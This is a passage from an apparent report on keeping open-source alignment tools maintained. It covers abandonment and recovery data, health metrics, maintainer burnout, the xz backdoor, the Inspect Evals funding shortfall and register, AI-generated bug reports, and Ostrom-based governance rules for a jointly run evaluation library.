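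In 86% of the recoveries, one new person was enough. About half of the recovered projects relied entirely on people who had contributed before the departure. The new developer arrived within a year in 64% of cases and in the second year in another 23%. This suggests that funders should act in the first year, although projects that attract someone quickly may have been in better shape. Fifty-nine percent of first abandonments happened within two years of the project's start, when many research tools are still part of someone's thesis work.

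The researchers wrote to the people who had taken over and received 33 replies. Seventeen said they had stepped in because they used the software. Respondents most often said that friendly and active owners or members had helped them. The most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting access to the main repository. A departing maintainer can remove the access obstacle in a few minutes by giving a second person the right to publish releases.

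Among alignment tools, abandonment is probably more common than 16% and recovery is probably rarer than 41%. The study counted a project as abandoned only if its key people made their last changes at least a year before the project's last change. That leaves out projects where everyone stops work on the same day, which is how one-person tools often end. The researchers also excluded projects that their owners had labelled unmaintained and projects with less than two years of development. Recovery is probably rarer because every abandoned project in the study still had somebody submitting changes a year or more after the key people left.

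Some developers who seem to have left are only taking a break. Avelino and colleagues found that 18% of truck-factor developers had returned after going more than a year without making a change. With a cutoff of three months, the figure was 62%. *Myth* (2024) summarises a separate study of 18 projects, which found that every core developer took at least one break and that those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. Asking a silent maintainer about her plans takes little effort and is worth doing before looking for a successor.

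Recovery can also be brief. *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) examined 750 scientific software projects that had gone quiet and then shown new activity. Most commonly, projects recovered and then declined again (32%), while about 28% recovered and stayed active. In 11.5% of cases, the apparent revival was only automated changes or a single burst of work. The sample favours well-known projects, so these are not rates for scientific software in general, but it resembles alignment tools more closely than a sample of popular web frameworks would. A grant that revives a tool should include a plan for who will maintain it two years later.

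### Checking a project's condition

Once the important projects and their maintainers are known, the remaining step is to judge whether each project is healthy. Several measures can help, and most track some form of activity.

CHAOSS (Community Health Analytics in Open Source Software), a Linux Foundation project, publishes standard definitions of health metrics. They include the time to a first response, the ratio of closed to opened pull requests, the frequency of releases, and the smallest number of people who make half of all contributions. The metrics are mainly useful for comparing a project with its own past, such as noticing that a library that released every month last year has released only once this year. Comparing different projects is riskier, because no single threshold suits both a two-person library and an operating system. In a small library that gets six pull requests in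 a quarter, one holiday can also double the median response time.

Response time shows whether anyone is actively maintaining a tool, and it affects whether contributors stay. One developer in the 2019 survey named the existing maintainer's responsiveness as the key reason he kept contributing. But the usual way of calculating response time leaves out reports that never get an answer. If maintainers receive ten reports, answer six within a day and never answer the other four, their average response time is under a day. The share of all reports answered within two weeks is more informative, and in this example it would be 60%. An automatic "thank you for your report" should not count as an answer. The maintainers of Inspect Evals have set response-time targets for themselves, which makes their record easier to judge.

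The OpenSSF Scorecard, from the Open Source Security Foundation, is a program that scores a repository from 0 to 10 on each of a series of checks. Most of the checks cover security practices, such as whether someone reviews changes before merging them. A high score on that check shows that someone reviews the changes, but not that they review them carefully. The Maintained check uses commits (saved changes to the code) and issue activity from the past 90 days. Tsakpinis and colleagues used this score in their model because it was easy to calculate consistently. They did not claim that it measures a project's overall health.

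Recent activity helps distinguish active software packages from declining ones. *MALTA* (2026) tested a measure built from recent commits and releases, which would rank an active package above a declining one about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough for choosing which projects to look at first, but a poor basis for cutting off a grant.

Many of the errors concern software that is quiet for good reasons. *Exploring Sustainability in Scientific Software through Code Quality & Test Coverage Metrics* (2026) describes a forecasting method for deep learning packages that labels a package dormant if it averaged less than one commit a month in the year before its last commit. A small, finished library could easily meet that description. The choice of cutoff also matters. When Malviya Thakur and colleagues applied different cutoffs to 18,030 scientific projects, all of them counted as abandoned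 with a cutoff of one month, but only 8,010 did with a cutoff of 36 months. The researchers could not tell from the repositories why more than half of the projects in their sample had gone quiet. Among the rest, 156 had stopped after completing a feature or milestone, and 29 after the research behind them was finished.

You can tell a finished library from an abandoned one by installing it with the current version of Python, running its tests, and reporting any real fault you find. A finished library should pass the tests, and somebody should answer the report. Few alignment tools can stay finished for long, but a dataset loader or a statistics package might.

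Activity measures also make overstretched projects look healthy. A library with daily commits, monthly releases and answers within hours would do well on every measure so far except the truck factor, though one person may be doing all the work at night. Tom's Hardware reports that Nick Wellnhofer stepped down in September 2025 from maintaining libxml2, a library that many operating systems use to read XML files, after years of work for little income. Commit counts don't indicate how much longer a maintainer will continue, so screening for burnout has to rely on asking people.

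When funding depends on a measure, projects have a reason to game it. A maintainer can split one change into ten commits, close old reports without solving them, or have a script answer new ones immediately. Maintainers may do this in good faith, since the same scripts also save work. The automated "revivals" in *Beyond the Grave* show how easily automated activity can pass for maintenance. A funder can reduce the effect of gaming by using published figures only to decide which projects to examine, and then reading the last twenty reports and pull requests in each.

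### Forecasting which projects survive

Some researchers have tried to predict a project's future from its early activity. Their main source of data is the Apache Incubator, where the Apache Software Foundation mentors new projects, usually for one to three years, and then either "graduates" them to full status or retires them. Researchers therefore have an official outcome for each project, which GitHub doesn't provide.

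The forecasters build two networks for each month, one showing who replied to whom and the other linking people who changed the same files. From these they calculate figures such as the number of active people and the number who were also active the month before. A neural network then takes the monthly figures in order and estimates the chance of graduation. The original model reached 93% accuracy within eight months of a project's entry, according to *Exploring Sustainability in Scientific Software through Code Quality & Test Coverage Metrics*. The team that developed the model also built APEX, a dashboard that shows a project's estimated chances month by month. *Exploring Apache Incubator Project Trajectories with APEX* (2022) presents the dashboard as an early warning that would let a project correct its course.

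Ashok, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability*, tested how well such forecasts carry over from one group of projects to another. They trained models on 262 Apache projects, 161 from the Eclipse Foundation, 20 from the mapping foundation OSGeo and 21 from GitHub. Their F1 scores combine how often a model's predictions are right with how many of the real cases it finds. Their best Apache model scored 96% on other Apache projects, but the same type of model trained on Apache scored only 71% on Eclipse projects.

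A rule that predicted graduation for every Eclipse project would beat that 71%, scoring about 83% on the same measure, because 142 of the 161 projects graduated. The model trained on Eclipse's own projects scored 90%, only moderately better than this rule. The Apache result is more impressive, because the same rule would score about 69% there. The Eclipse model was also trained on few failures, because the researchers could obtain usable records for only 19 of the 183 projects the foundation had retired.

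Graduation also differs from survival. A project graduates when it meets a foundation's standards for governance, licensing and a varied group of contributors, and a project may retire because it has done its job. A model trained on Apache projects would predict failure for an alignment library with two developers and no mailing list, whatever its prospects. Alignment funders should not use these forecasts to choose between tools, but they can use one of the signals. The number of people who take part in discussions two months in a row was a strong predictor for both Apache and Eclipse projects, and anyone can count it by hand for a small project. This is only a correlation, and persuading more people to post comments would not by itself keep a library alive.

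### A checklist for alignment tools

General health measures don't show whether a tool supports the models alignment researchers want to study now, or whether it still reproduces published results. For example, commit counts alone would not have shown how far TransformerLens had fallen behind on new models before version 3.0. The following checks cover both needs as well as general health.

- Name the research groups and evaluations that would have to stop within a month if the tool broke. If there are none, the remaining checks can wait.
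- Install the tool in an empty environment with a current version of Python and run its tests. List any dependency that has one maintainer and no obvious substitute.
- Calculate the truck factor for the shared code without the people who have left. Check that at least two people can publish a release.
- Read the last twenty issues and pull requests. Note how many received an answer from a person within two weeks, and whether the same person gave all of them.
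- If the project has been quiet for three months, ask the maintainer why. If it has been busy, ask her how long she can keep it up.
- Try the tool on three models that its users currently want to study. Find out how long after each model's release the support arrived, and whether a maintainer or a frustrated user added it.
- For a library, run a model through it and through the model's original code, and compare the outputs. This is how a user could have noticed the RoPE fault in TransformerLens.
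- For an evaluation, rerun it on a model from the original paper and compare the scores, after deciding how large a difference would count as a failure. A model with downloadable weights is the best choice, because a company can change or withdraw one that it offers only online.

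## Limiting the load on maintainers

A busy project can be more likely to lose its maintainer than a quiet one, because new users add work and few of them can help with it. Any user may report a fault, ask a question or propose a change, but very few can review changes, so a project's users can increase a hundredfold while it still has only one or two reviewers.

### How popularity becomes overload

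Suppose a maintainer can handle 20 requests a week, and every hundred users send two a week on average. With 500 users, she gets 10 requests a week and has half her time left for her own plans. With 1,200 users, she gets 24, and the backlog grows by about 200 a year. Working through a weekend would shrink the backlog only temporarily, because requests would still arrive faster than she can handle them.

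The trouble starts well before that point. Requests arrive irregularly and some take far longer than others, so a queue forms in bad weeks even if she has enough time on average. The simplest model in queueing theory assumes random arrivals and random handling times, and gives:

average time to finish a request = 1 / (requests she can handle per week − requests that arrive per week)

| Users | Requests per week | Average time to finish one |
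|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | Half a working day |
| 800 | 16 | 1.25 working days |
| 900 | 18 | 2.5 working days |
| 950 | 19 | 5 working days |
| 1,000 or more | 20 or more | Grows without limit |

The first 400 extra users add two days to the wait, and the next 50 add another two and a half. Real requests don't follow the model exactly, but a team that wants to answer quickly needs spare time in an ordinary week. A maintainer who has always answered users quickly may also get little warning that she is near her limit.

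### What maintainers report

Tidelift, which pays maintainers, surveyed more than 400 of them in mid-2024. Grams reports in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 60% called themselves unpaid hobbyists. That total combines the 16% who did not want pay with the 44% who would have welcomed it. Only 12% earned most or all of their income from maintenance.

Grams reports in *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless* that the share who had quit or considered quitting was also 60%. In the previous survey, from late 2022, the total was 58%, which Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* splits into 22% who had quit and 36% who had only considered it. The question covered any one of their projects, so someone who dropped one library out of five and happily kept the rest would still count as having quit. The most common reasons in that survey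 were competing priorities in life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%), ahead of poor pay (38%).

Grams reports that in 2024, half of maintainers chose the lack of pay as something they disliked about the work, 48% felt unappreciated and 43% said it added to their stress. Only 17% said it took too much of their time, down from 31% in 2021, which weakens the case that hours alone drive people out. But the answers depend on the options offered. The share choosing stress fell from 54% to 43% when Tidelift put "underappreciated" back on the list, and many respondents wrote about time and family when they could answer in their own words.

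*Opinionated summary of Tidelift State of Open Source Maintainer report*, a forum post about the full results, reports a sample of 437 people after screening, mostly from Europe and North America. Of the unpaid maintainers, 78% worked ten hours a week or less. All respondents still maintained a project, so the survey missed people who had stopped maintaining altogether. Tidelift also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells a service meant to address unpaid maintenance.

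For her 2025 report *Burnout in Open Source*, psychologist Miranda Heath reviewed academic research, analysed what developers had written or said about burnout, and interviewed some of them. According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*, the sample was 57 community texts and seven interviews, and Sentry, a software company, paid for the work. Heath identified six causes of burnout: difficulty getting paid, workload, unrewarding tasks, hostile users, an excessive sense of responsibility, and pressure to prove oneself.

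She describes burnout as an imbalance between what drains people and what restores them. Working a "double shift", with a paid job by day and users to answer at night, drains people more and leaves them less time to recover. In a 2026 talk at the FOSDEM conference, Heath, like Eghbal, linked burnout to a project's popularity, which brings in users from outside the community who do not expect to help in return.

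This evidence helps explain how burnout happens but reveals little about how often, because people who write publicly about burning out are unlikely to be typical, and most of the texts came from white men. Heath's observation about those who avoided burnout is still useful. They ignored bug reports that lacked a short example reproducing the problem, and put no more effort into reviewing a change than its author had put into writing it. Heath doesn't think teaching everyone to do this is the answer, since conscientious people find it hard to refuse. She would rather see maintainers paid and treated better by users.

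### Looking for burnout in public records

Sanko, Tian and Guizani (2026), in *BurnRiSc*, tried to detect burnout from GitHub activity because surveys reach people too late or not at all. They calculate 14 signals for each contributor every month. They treat seven as signs of exhaustion, such as work at unusual hours and flatter language, and seven as signs of disengagement, such as fewer commits and more abandoned pull requests. The program compares each signal with the same person's past, so that a developer's naturally high output doesn't count as a sign of burnout. It then combines the signals into a risk score between 0 and 1.

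The researchers tested the score on 68 contributors to ten projects. Ten contributors had publicly said they were burned out, twelve had suddenly become much less active, and the other 46 served as a comparison. In six of the ten disclosed cases, the score stayed above the threshold for at least three months, beginning 6 to 15 months before the disclosure. Including brief peaks raised this to eight. But 11 of the 46 comparison contributors also crossed the threshold at some point.

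If those rates held in a group of 100 contributors, ten of them close to burnout, the program would flag eight of the ten and about 22 of the others. That overstates the false alarms somewhat, because the researchers counted them over whole careers but counted the true cases over two years, and some of the 11 may have burned out without saying so. The detection rate may also be too high, because the researchers chose the weights of the 14 signals using the same ten cases. When they left each case out in turn and refitted the weights, seven of the ten still scored above most of the comparison group.

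Few alignment tool projects could use the program. It needs three years of a contributor's history, and Inspect Evals hasn't existed that long. Language models that write commit messages or code would also distort several signals. Sanko and colleagues warn against using the program to evaluate people, who would then have a reason to hide the signs. A funder who asks a maintainer how she is coping should make clear that she won't lose the grant for answering honestly.

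### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it for years, largely alone. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. The following spring, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that patches were waiting too long, and called for a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He also reminded them that this was an unpaid hobby project. He was already thinking of giving Jia Tan a larger role.

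By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. The xz versions from February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many Linux servers through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that his logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to xz, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoored versions had mostly reached only test releases of Linux.

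The accounts that complained had almost no other presence online, and investigators widely suspect that they belonged to the attacker. Grams calls the campaign a multi-year effort against Collin. The pressure may not have been decisive, since Jia Tan's patches were good and a rested maintainer might have promoted him too. But a project with three active maintainers would have been a harder target, because complaints about delays would have been less plausible and two other people might have looked at the newcomer's work.

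The case complicates the usual advice that a lone maintainer should find a second, because Jia Tan was the second maintainer. Requiring two people to approve every change would help, but that requirement had to be dropped from the first full version of SLSA, a set of standards against software tampering, because so many projects have only one maintainer. Grams found that 61% of unpaid maintainers worked alone, compared with 26% of paid ones, though he could not tell whether pay leads to more maintainers or larger projects attract both pay and maintainers.

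A small project can let a newcomer sort reports and review changes long before letting them publish releases. It can also have a program build each release directly from the public code. Part of the xz backdoor was only in the release files, where reviewers of the public code would not have seen it. Alignment tools are attractive targets because a corrupted release of Inspect could run on the same machines as unreleased models.

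### Inspect Evals runs short

Inspect Evals has an unusually well documented history of overload. It began in May 2024 as a few examples of how to use Inspect, and its maintainers invited outsiders to add more. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week groups in which one manager supervised 5 to 10 volunteer engineers, who each rebuilt published evaluations for the collection.

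Checking this work took time. The maintainers wanted a new version's scores to fall within 5% of the original results. The scores often fell outside that range because papers leave out settings such as the exact model version, and somebody then had to investigate. Volunteers usually tested only part of the data, capped at $100 or 10% to 20% of the questions. They also read logs by hand to check that a model had failed because of the task and not a broken tool. Whenever an evaluation changed, somebody had to repeat the manual tests. Volunteers could leave after five weeks, and each group added permanently to the workload because its evaluations remained.

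In September 2025 Arcadia Impact, which then ran the collection under contract to UK AISI, published an appeal for money. Users had complained of slow answers, so the maintainers had set targets: a first response to each pull request within three days, follow-ups within 24 hours, and a response to each bug report within three days, usually with a fix. They estimated from past data that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering, but they expected to have fewer than 45. These figures are probably weekly; the appeal does not state the period, but 1.2 full-time posts at 37.5 hours come to exactly 45 hours a week.

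The maintainers had asked UK AISI to increase the team from 1.5 posts to 3.0, but were left with 1.2. Arcadia Impact blamed this on budget constraints at UK AISI and a new requirement to pay 20% value-added tax out of the contract, which was worth £53,000 for September to November.

Those hours included only the time spent answering people. Six staff at UK AISI and two at its American counterpart, CAISI, had sent detailed complaints about the evaluations. Some did not trust the code and ran their own checks, which duplicated work. A new major version of a Hugging Face package had stopped some evaluations from working, and changes of this kind could also alter an evaluation's behaviour without anyone noticing. The maintainers did not have time to fix such problems before users encountered them.

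Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 in bridge funding to keep the project going until it found longer-term support. It expected the money to pay for about three full-time posts until the end of November. It got the full amount on Manifund, a platform where regrantors award small grants on their own judgement. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave $10,000 and Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

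### The register and what it moved

Inspect Evals grew to more than 120 evaluations. On 8 May 2026, its maintainers stopped accepting code for new ones. Authors now keep new evaluations in their own repositories and submit a short file linking to each one, and the maintainers list these in a public register. The project's *About the Register* gives two non-financial reasons for the change.

Evaluations must use fixed package versions to give the same results over time, but two evaluations in one large collection may need different versions of the same package. Installing each evaluation separately prevents an update to one from breaking the other. Users also want reliable evaluations, but thorough checks on every submission discouraged contributors and took more work than the team could sustain. The maintainers cite Helm, a tool for installing software on server clusters, whose shared collection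 of packages also grew too large and was replaced by an index of packages kept elsewhere.

These are good technical reasons that would apply even to a well-funded team. But the shortage of engineers probably also played a part, since the same maintainers had said eight months earlier that they could not keep up.

Generality Labs, the collection's current maintainer, also publishes a template for authors who build evaluations in their own repositories. The template contains the best-practice guide and the checklist that reviewers previously enforced. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, these are now only aids for authors who want to check their own work. Most of the quality checks on a registered evaluation are also just information for users, and failing them doesn't prevent the evaluation from being listed. This moves some of the checking back to users, who complained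 in 2025 about having to do it.

The register also leaves the old evaluations in place, so the maintainers still have more than 120 to look after. According to the guide in late May, outside corrections to them were welcome and would be reviewed within a couple of days. Later in 2026 the maintainers restricted pull requests to people they had already approved. They ask everyone else to report the problem and upload logs that demonstrate it, according to the notice UK AISI publishes with version 0.30.0, which gives no reason for the change. One plausible benefit is that maintainers can tell from a log whether the reporter ran the evaluation, while a proposed fix may take an hour to read and turn out to be wrong.

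### Machine-generated reports and pull requests

Until recently, people needed some understanding of the code to write a plausible patch, which limited submissions. Heath found developers complaining that AI coding tools had removed that limit and brought them more pull requests of lower quality. She adds that the tools do the creative part of the work and leave people to search for subtle errors in code that looks competent.

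The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 it paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless text from language models, and that only about 5% of all reports described a real flaw. Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team between half an hour and three hours each. Even at the lower end, that is 1.5 hours of work per report, or 30 hours for each real flaw. Language models account for only part of this workload, because many of the bad reports came from people.

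Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026 to remove the incentive to send unchecked reports. Some AI-assisted reports were useful, such as a researcher's list of possible faults in autumn 2025 that led to dozens of corrections in curl. By spring 2026, Stenberg said that good AI-assisted reports had largely replaced the worthless ones and were taking up hours of his day. Maintainers therefore can't count on better models to reduce the load, because somebody has to repair the fault that a correct report identifies, whereas a false report can be closed.

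Alignment tools offer few cash rewards, but their users have better access to coding agents than almost anyone, and many want a public record of contributions. Inspect Evals encourages contributors to use agents but requires a person to review and test generated code before submitting it. A pull request opened by an agent must remain a draft until a person has done this. Contributors must write their own replies to human reviewers. A language model does the first review, so contributors can correct simple mistakes before a maintainer reads the submission.

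Inspect Evals uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check whether an evaluation submitted to its register runs, matches its description and looks safe. The agent can block a listing, but maintainers can overrule it and authors can appeal. This screening is much cheaper than human review, which matters when submissions take almost no effort to produce. It also adds a tool that somebody has to maintain, and it gives the agent a much smaller role than running a project.

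### Choosing what to cut

In September 2025, Inspect Evals had to cut about a third of its work or increase its engineering hours by half. Some remedies can close more of such a gap than others, and most shift the work to someone else.

| Remedy | What it saves | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Future work on everything the project declines | Users with unusual needs, who must build their own version |
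| Closed contributions | Reviewing and discussing outside changes | Users, who wait for a maintainer to make each fix, and the project, which trains fewer successors |
| Rotation of duties | Interruptions, but no hours in total | The team, which must keep several people able to answer |
| Paid triage (sorting and reproducing reports) | Maintainers' time on reports that need no expert | The funder |
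| External hosting | Review, testing and upkeep of new parts | Authors, who maintain their own code, and users, who judge its quality |

Narrowing the scope is easiest at the beginning, because declining a feature takes minutes and removing it later upsets the people who use it. From early on, Inspect Evals had selection rules that favored evaluations that other researchers already cited and that the best models had not yet mastered. The rules generally excluded evaluations that individuals had designed and nobody else had published or adopted. The collection still grew to 120 evaluations, so a project probably needs to limit how many contributions it accepts as well as set standards for their quality.

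Closing contributions saves maintainers time immediately, but it later leaves the project with fewer people who could become maintainers. Matt Fisher, for example, joined Arcadia Impact's engineering group as a volunteer in July 2024 and was the main senior engineer on Inspect Evals by January 2025. A project that accepts changes only from approved people should therefore publish how newcomers can earn approval and reserve a few suitable tasks for those trying to earn it.

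In a rotation, one person answers everybody for a week while the others work undisturbed. This would not have closed the gap at Inspect Evals, because the total hours stay the same. But it relieves the feeling Heath describes of being the only person who can keep a project alive, and it requires several people to learn the code, which raises the truck factor.

Whether paid triage helps depends on how the maintainer spends her time. If she spends ten hours a week working out which reports are real, a part-time assistant could take over most of that work. If she spends those hours reviewing difficult changes, the assistant will save her very little time and will need supervision. She can find out by recording her hours by task for a month, and a funder should ask for that record before paying for an assistant.

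External hosting suits collections of evaluations, because one evaluation can fail without affecting the rest. An interpretability library has a shared core that somebody has to maintain in one place, but other parts might still be hosted externally. For example, researchers who want to use an obscure model in TransformerLens could in principle maintain its adapter themselves.

A solo maintainer without funding can't rotate duties or pay for triage. Hosting contributed code externally requires authors who will maintain it themselves. She can narrow the project's scope and stop accepting contributions today by posting a notice at the top of the repository. She should probably do this before the queue grows so long that strangers start demanding her replacement.

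## Setting rules for a jointly run tool

A lone maintainer can narrow her project's scope by posting a notice. When several organisations run a tool together, they first have to agree on who may post such a notice, whose requests take priority and who takes over when somebody leaves. Elinor Ostrom's research is the usual starting point for such rules, although she studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems.

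### Ostrom's eight principles

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it. Each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so everyone adds cows. The standard remedies were private ownership and state control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described groups that had shared resources for centuries without either. One was the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 let each villager graze only as many cows as he could feed through the winter. These communities convinced her that Hardin's model was too abstract, as Wurtz (2022) recounts in *Ostrom's Eight Design Principles for a Successfully Managed Commons*.

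Ostrom compared lasting commons with failed ones and drew eight design principles from them. According to Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, the arrangements found in lasting commons are usually absent from failed ones. This pattern comes from case studies of natural resources, and it doesn't prove that adopting the principles can save a commons.

Ostrom drew these principles from resources that people can use up. Maintainers' time can be used up too, though code cannot, and the right to decide on a release is also limited. If two laboratories want an evaluation to score refusals differently, the default settings can match only one laboratory's preference.

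Charlotte Hess and Ostrom extended the approach to knowledge in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007). They separate ideas, which nobody can use up, from the artifacts that record them, such as papers and databases, and from the facilities that store those artifacts. In an evaluation library, the method of a test is an idea, the code is an artifact, and the repository and test servers are facilities that somebody has to run. According to *Open Source Software Sustainability* (Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2022), Hess and Ostrom call the typical failure "collective inaction", in which too few people do the work. *Investigating the Institutional Designs of Free/Libre and Open Source Software Projects* (Schweik and English, 2007) similarly identifies abandonment as the tragedy that software projects need to avoid. Rules for software therefore have to bring in enough contributors as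 well as limit what people can demand.

### Rules for an invented evaluation library

Suppose three laboratories, a government institute and a changing group of independent researchers share a library of evaluations. Each laboratory lends an engineer for 10 hours a week and the institute lends one for 20, so the library has four maintainers who work a total of 50 hours a week. The table lists each principle, worded roughly as in Life Itself's *Elinor Ostrom's 8 Principles for Managing a Commons*, with a possible rule for the library.

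| Ostrom's principle | Rule for the library |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Anyone may use and copy the code. Only the four named maintainers may merge changes to shared code. |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Half the hours go to shared work, such as security fixes. Members divide the rest in proportion to the hours they give. |
| People affected by the rules can change them | Each laboratory and the institute has one vote, and independent researchers elect two people with one vote each. Changing a rule takes all but one of the votes. |
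| Monitoring | A maintainer from another organisation approves any change that affects scores. Every month, one maintainer publishes the hours worked and the requests still waiting. |
| Graduated sanctions | A member that stops contributing first gets a reminder, then loses its reserved hours, then its vote. |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Somebody from an uninvolved organisation decides within a week. Until then, the library keeps working as before. |
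| Outside authorities respect the group's rules | Each employer agrees in writing not to tell its engineer how to review other members' changes. |
| Nested levels of responsibility | Authors decide about their own evaluations, maintainers about the shared code, and the six voters about the rules. |

The rule for dividing the hours resembles Törbel's rule about cows. After 25 hours of shared work each week, each laboratory can direct 5 hours and the institute 10. Independent researchers have no reserved hours, but they benefit from the shared work.

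A laboratory that only downloads the code does no harm, and the open-source licence would not let the group exclude it. It becomes a problem when it asks for features and reviews but supplies no work, so the sanctions take away its claim on other people's time. After one missed month it gets a private reminder, after three the others share its 5 hours, and after six it loses its vote. It gets everything back when it starts contributing again. The first step is mild because the engineer may be ill, and a harsh penalty could lead the laboratory to develop its own fork.

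No single voter can block a rule change, and the laboratories and the institute cannot pass one without a vote from at least one of the independent researchers. Contributing more hours gives a member more of the maintainers' time but no extra votes. *TwoStepDemocracy* (Verlaan and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a prototype with a similar separation, in which users vote on software changes and pay for them, but paying gives them no extra voting power. The prototype works technically, though its developers have yet to find out whether real communities would use it.

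Projects at the Apache Software Foundation usually choose to review changes either before or after merging them. *Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues, 2023) quotes a 2017 discussion in which a developer suggested reviewing changes before merging for code about to be released, and after merging for other code. The library could require review before merging for shared code and releases, but let authors merge corrections to their own evaluations and have them checked later. Changes that affect scores need a reviewer from another organisation because a laboratory has an interest in how well its own models do.

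A vote before each release gives people a reason to check it. Yin and colleagues quote one Apache project's rule that voting stays open for 72 hours and a release needs at least three votes in favour. When another Apache project, HCatalog, prepared to vote on its first release in 2011, its developers checked the installation process and found missing files. The library could adopt the 72-hour voting period and require approval from two organisations.

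Some of these rules should be easier to change than others. Following Ostrom, Schweik and English (2012), in *Internet Success*, distinguish three levels:

- Operational rules cover everyday work, such as how a change gets into the next release.
- Collective-choice rules determine who may approve changes and who may alter the everyday procedures.
- Constitutional rules include the licence, the way to change collective-choice rules, and who replaces a departing leader.

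The maintainers of the invented library could change a testing procedure in an afternoon, but only the voters could change who may merge.

Succession is easy to neglect because most open-source projects keep the arrangement they started with, in which the founder leads without formal accountability, according to *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025). Sharma and colleagues add that transferring leadership becomes harder as a community grows, so it helps to agree on a procedure early. In the library, each maintainer could name a deputy who already has the necessary access and takes over after 60 days of silence. The handover should be temporary at first, since Avelino and colleagues found that key developers often resume work after several months without making a change.

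Control of servers needs a similar arrangement. In 2016 a developer on the Apache project Airflow offered private test machines because Apache's own system was hindering volunteers. Yin and colleagues report that the community accepted, even though the developer could still remove anyone's access. The library could accept such an offer from a laboratory, but it should keep a second place to run its tests.

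### What separated successful from abandoned projects

*Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action* (Schweik and English, 2013) summarises the largest test of these ideas on software, which used data from SourceForge, the main website for open-source projects before GitHub. Schweik and English counted a project as successful if it had made at least three meaningful releases and was useful to at least a few people. Of 174,333 projects in 2009, 14% met that standard, 39% had been abandoned before a first release and 31% after one. The rest were active but had not yet met it.

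The researchers also invited the administrators of 50,000 projects to answer a survey about leadership, money and rules. They received 1,403 usable replies, under 3% of those invited, so the respondents may be unusual, especially those who still cared enough to reply about a project they had abandoned.

Before the first release, successful projects stood out mainly for having leaders who worked hard and set clear goals. After it, leadership and goals still mattered, but successful projects also had more users, bug reports, small tasks for newcomers and financial backing. A statistical model of this later stage classified 448 of 500 projects correctly. Its most important variable was the number of downloads, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a project already needed some users to count as a success. Many other factors made no detectable difference, including how modular the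 code was, how much the developers trusted one another and how similar their backgrounds were.

Projects could succeed without letting everyone affected take part in decisions, contrary to one of Ostrom's principles. Most of the successful projects had a "benevolent dictator", a single leader who makes the major decisions, but so did most of the abandoned ones. However, most of the teams had only one to three people, so they had little need for a voting system. Among the successful projects, larger ones had slightly more formal rules. Schweik (2013), in *Sustainability in Open Source Software Commons*, advises projects to keep their rules lean and informal and to formalise them as the team grows, though he had little evidence about teams of ten or more.

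The hypothetical library has only four maintainers, but each works for a different employer. A single leader might suit them technically, yet the other laboratories would have to trust a competitor's employee to decide how the library scores their models. The SourceForge data can't show whether that would work.

### Rules and survival in the Apache Incubator

Projects in the Apache Incubator leave better records of how they govern themselves because they have to hold most discussions on public mailing lists. Yin and colleagues studied 253 projects, of which 204 graduated to full Apache status and 49 retired. They trained a language model to find sentences that state a rule or norm, such as the 72-hour voting period. In a test, about two-thirds of the sentences it flagged did state one, and it found about two-thirds of all the sentences that did. It then flagged 313,140 sentences in 1.2 million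 emails.

Mentors, established developers and other contributors all discussed rules more in projects that graduated than in projects that were retired. But the graduated projects were also larger and had more email of every kind. The comparison counted rule statements rather than measuring their share of all messages, so the difference may mostly reflect project size.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether changes in rule discussion helped predict later changes in how people worked together, and the reverse. They found a link in 31 of 72 tests, with some in each direction. The method, Granger causality, shows that one change tends to come before another. It did not show whether discussing rules made a project more or less active, or by how much, and an approaching release could have caused both kinds of change.

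Chakraborti and colleagues measured how much attention 208 Apache Incubator projects gave to the topics on which Apache has most rules, and how closely their discussions of those topics resembled the official policies. Projects followed the policies Apache had spelled out, but gave much of their attention to other matters. Both measures had at most a limited association with graduation. This is evidence against writing a long rulebook, but not against having rules at all, since every project had to meet Apache's basic requirements. To graduate, a project needs at least two releases, a compliant licence, and developers with merge rights from at least three organisations.

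Participation in decisions is the only one of Ostrom's principles that these studies come close to testing, and the results are mixed. The SourceForge data didn't support it for small teams, but Chakraborti and colleagues cite earlier work by Heckman and colleagues, which found that developers and users took a more active part in decisions in projects that performed well. Because every Incubator project has restricted merge rights, regular progress reports, its own management committee and a foundation above it, comparing graduated projects with retired ones can't show whether boundaries, monitoring, self-government or nested levels matter. None of the results describes what happened when projects divided benefits in proportion to work, used graduated sanctions or had a quick, easy way to settle disputes, so the evidence for those rules still comes from Ostrom's work on fisheries and pastures.

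### Are rules worth their cost?

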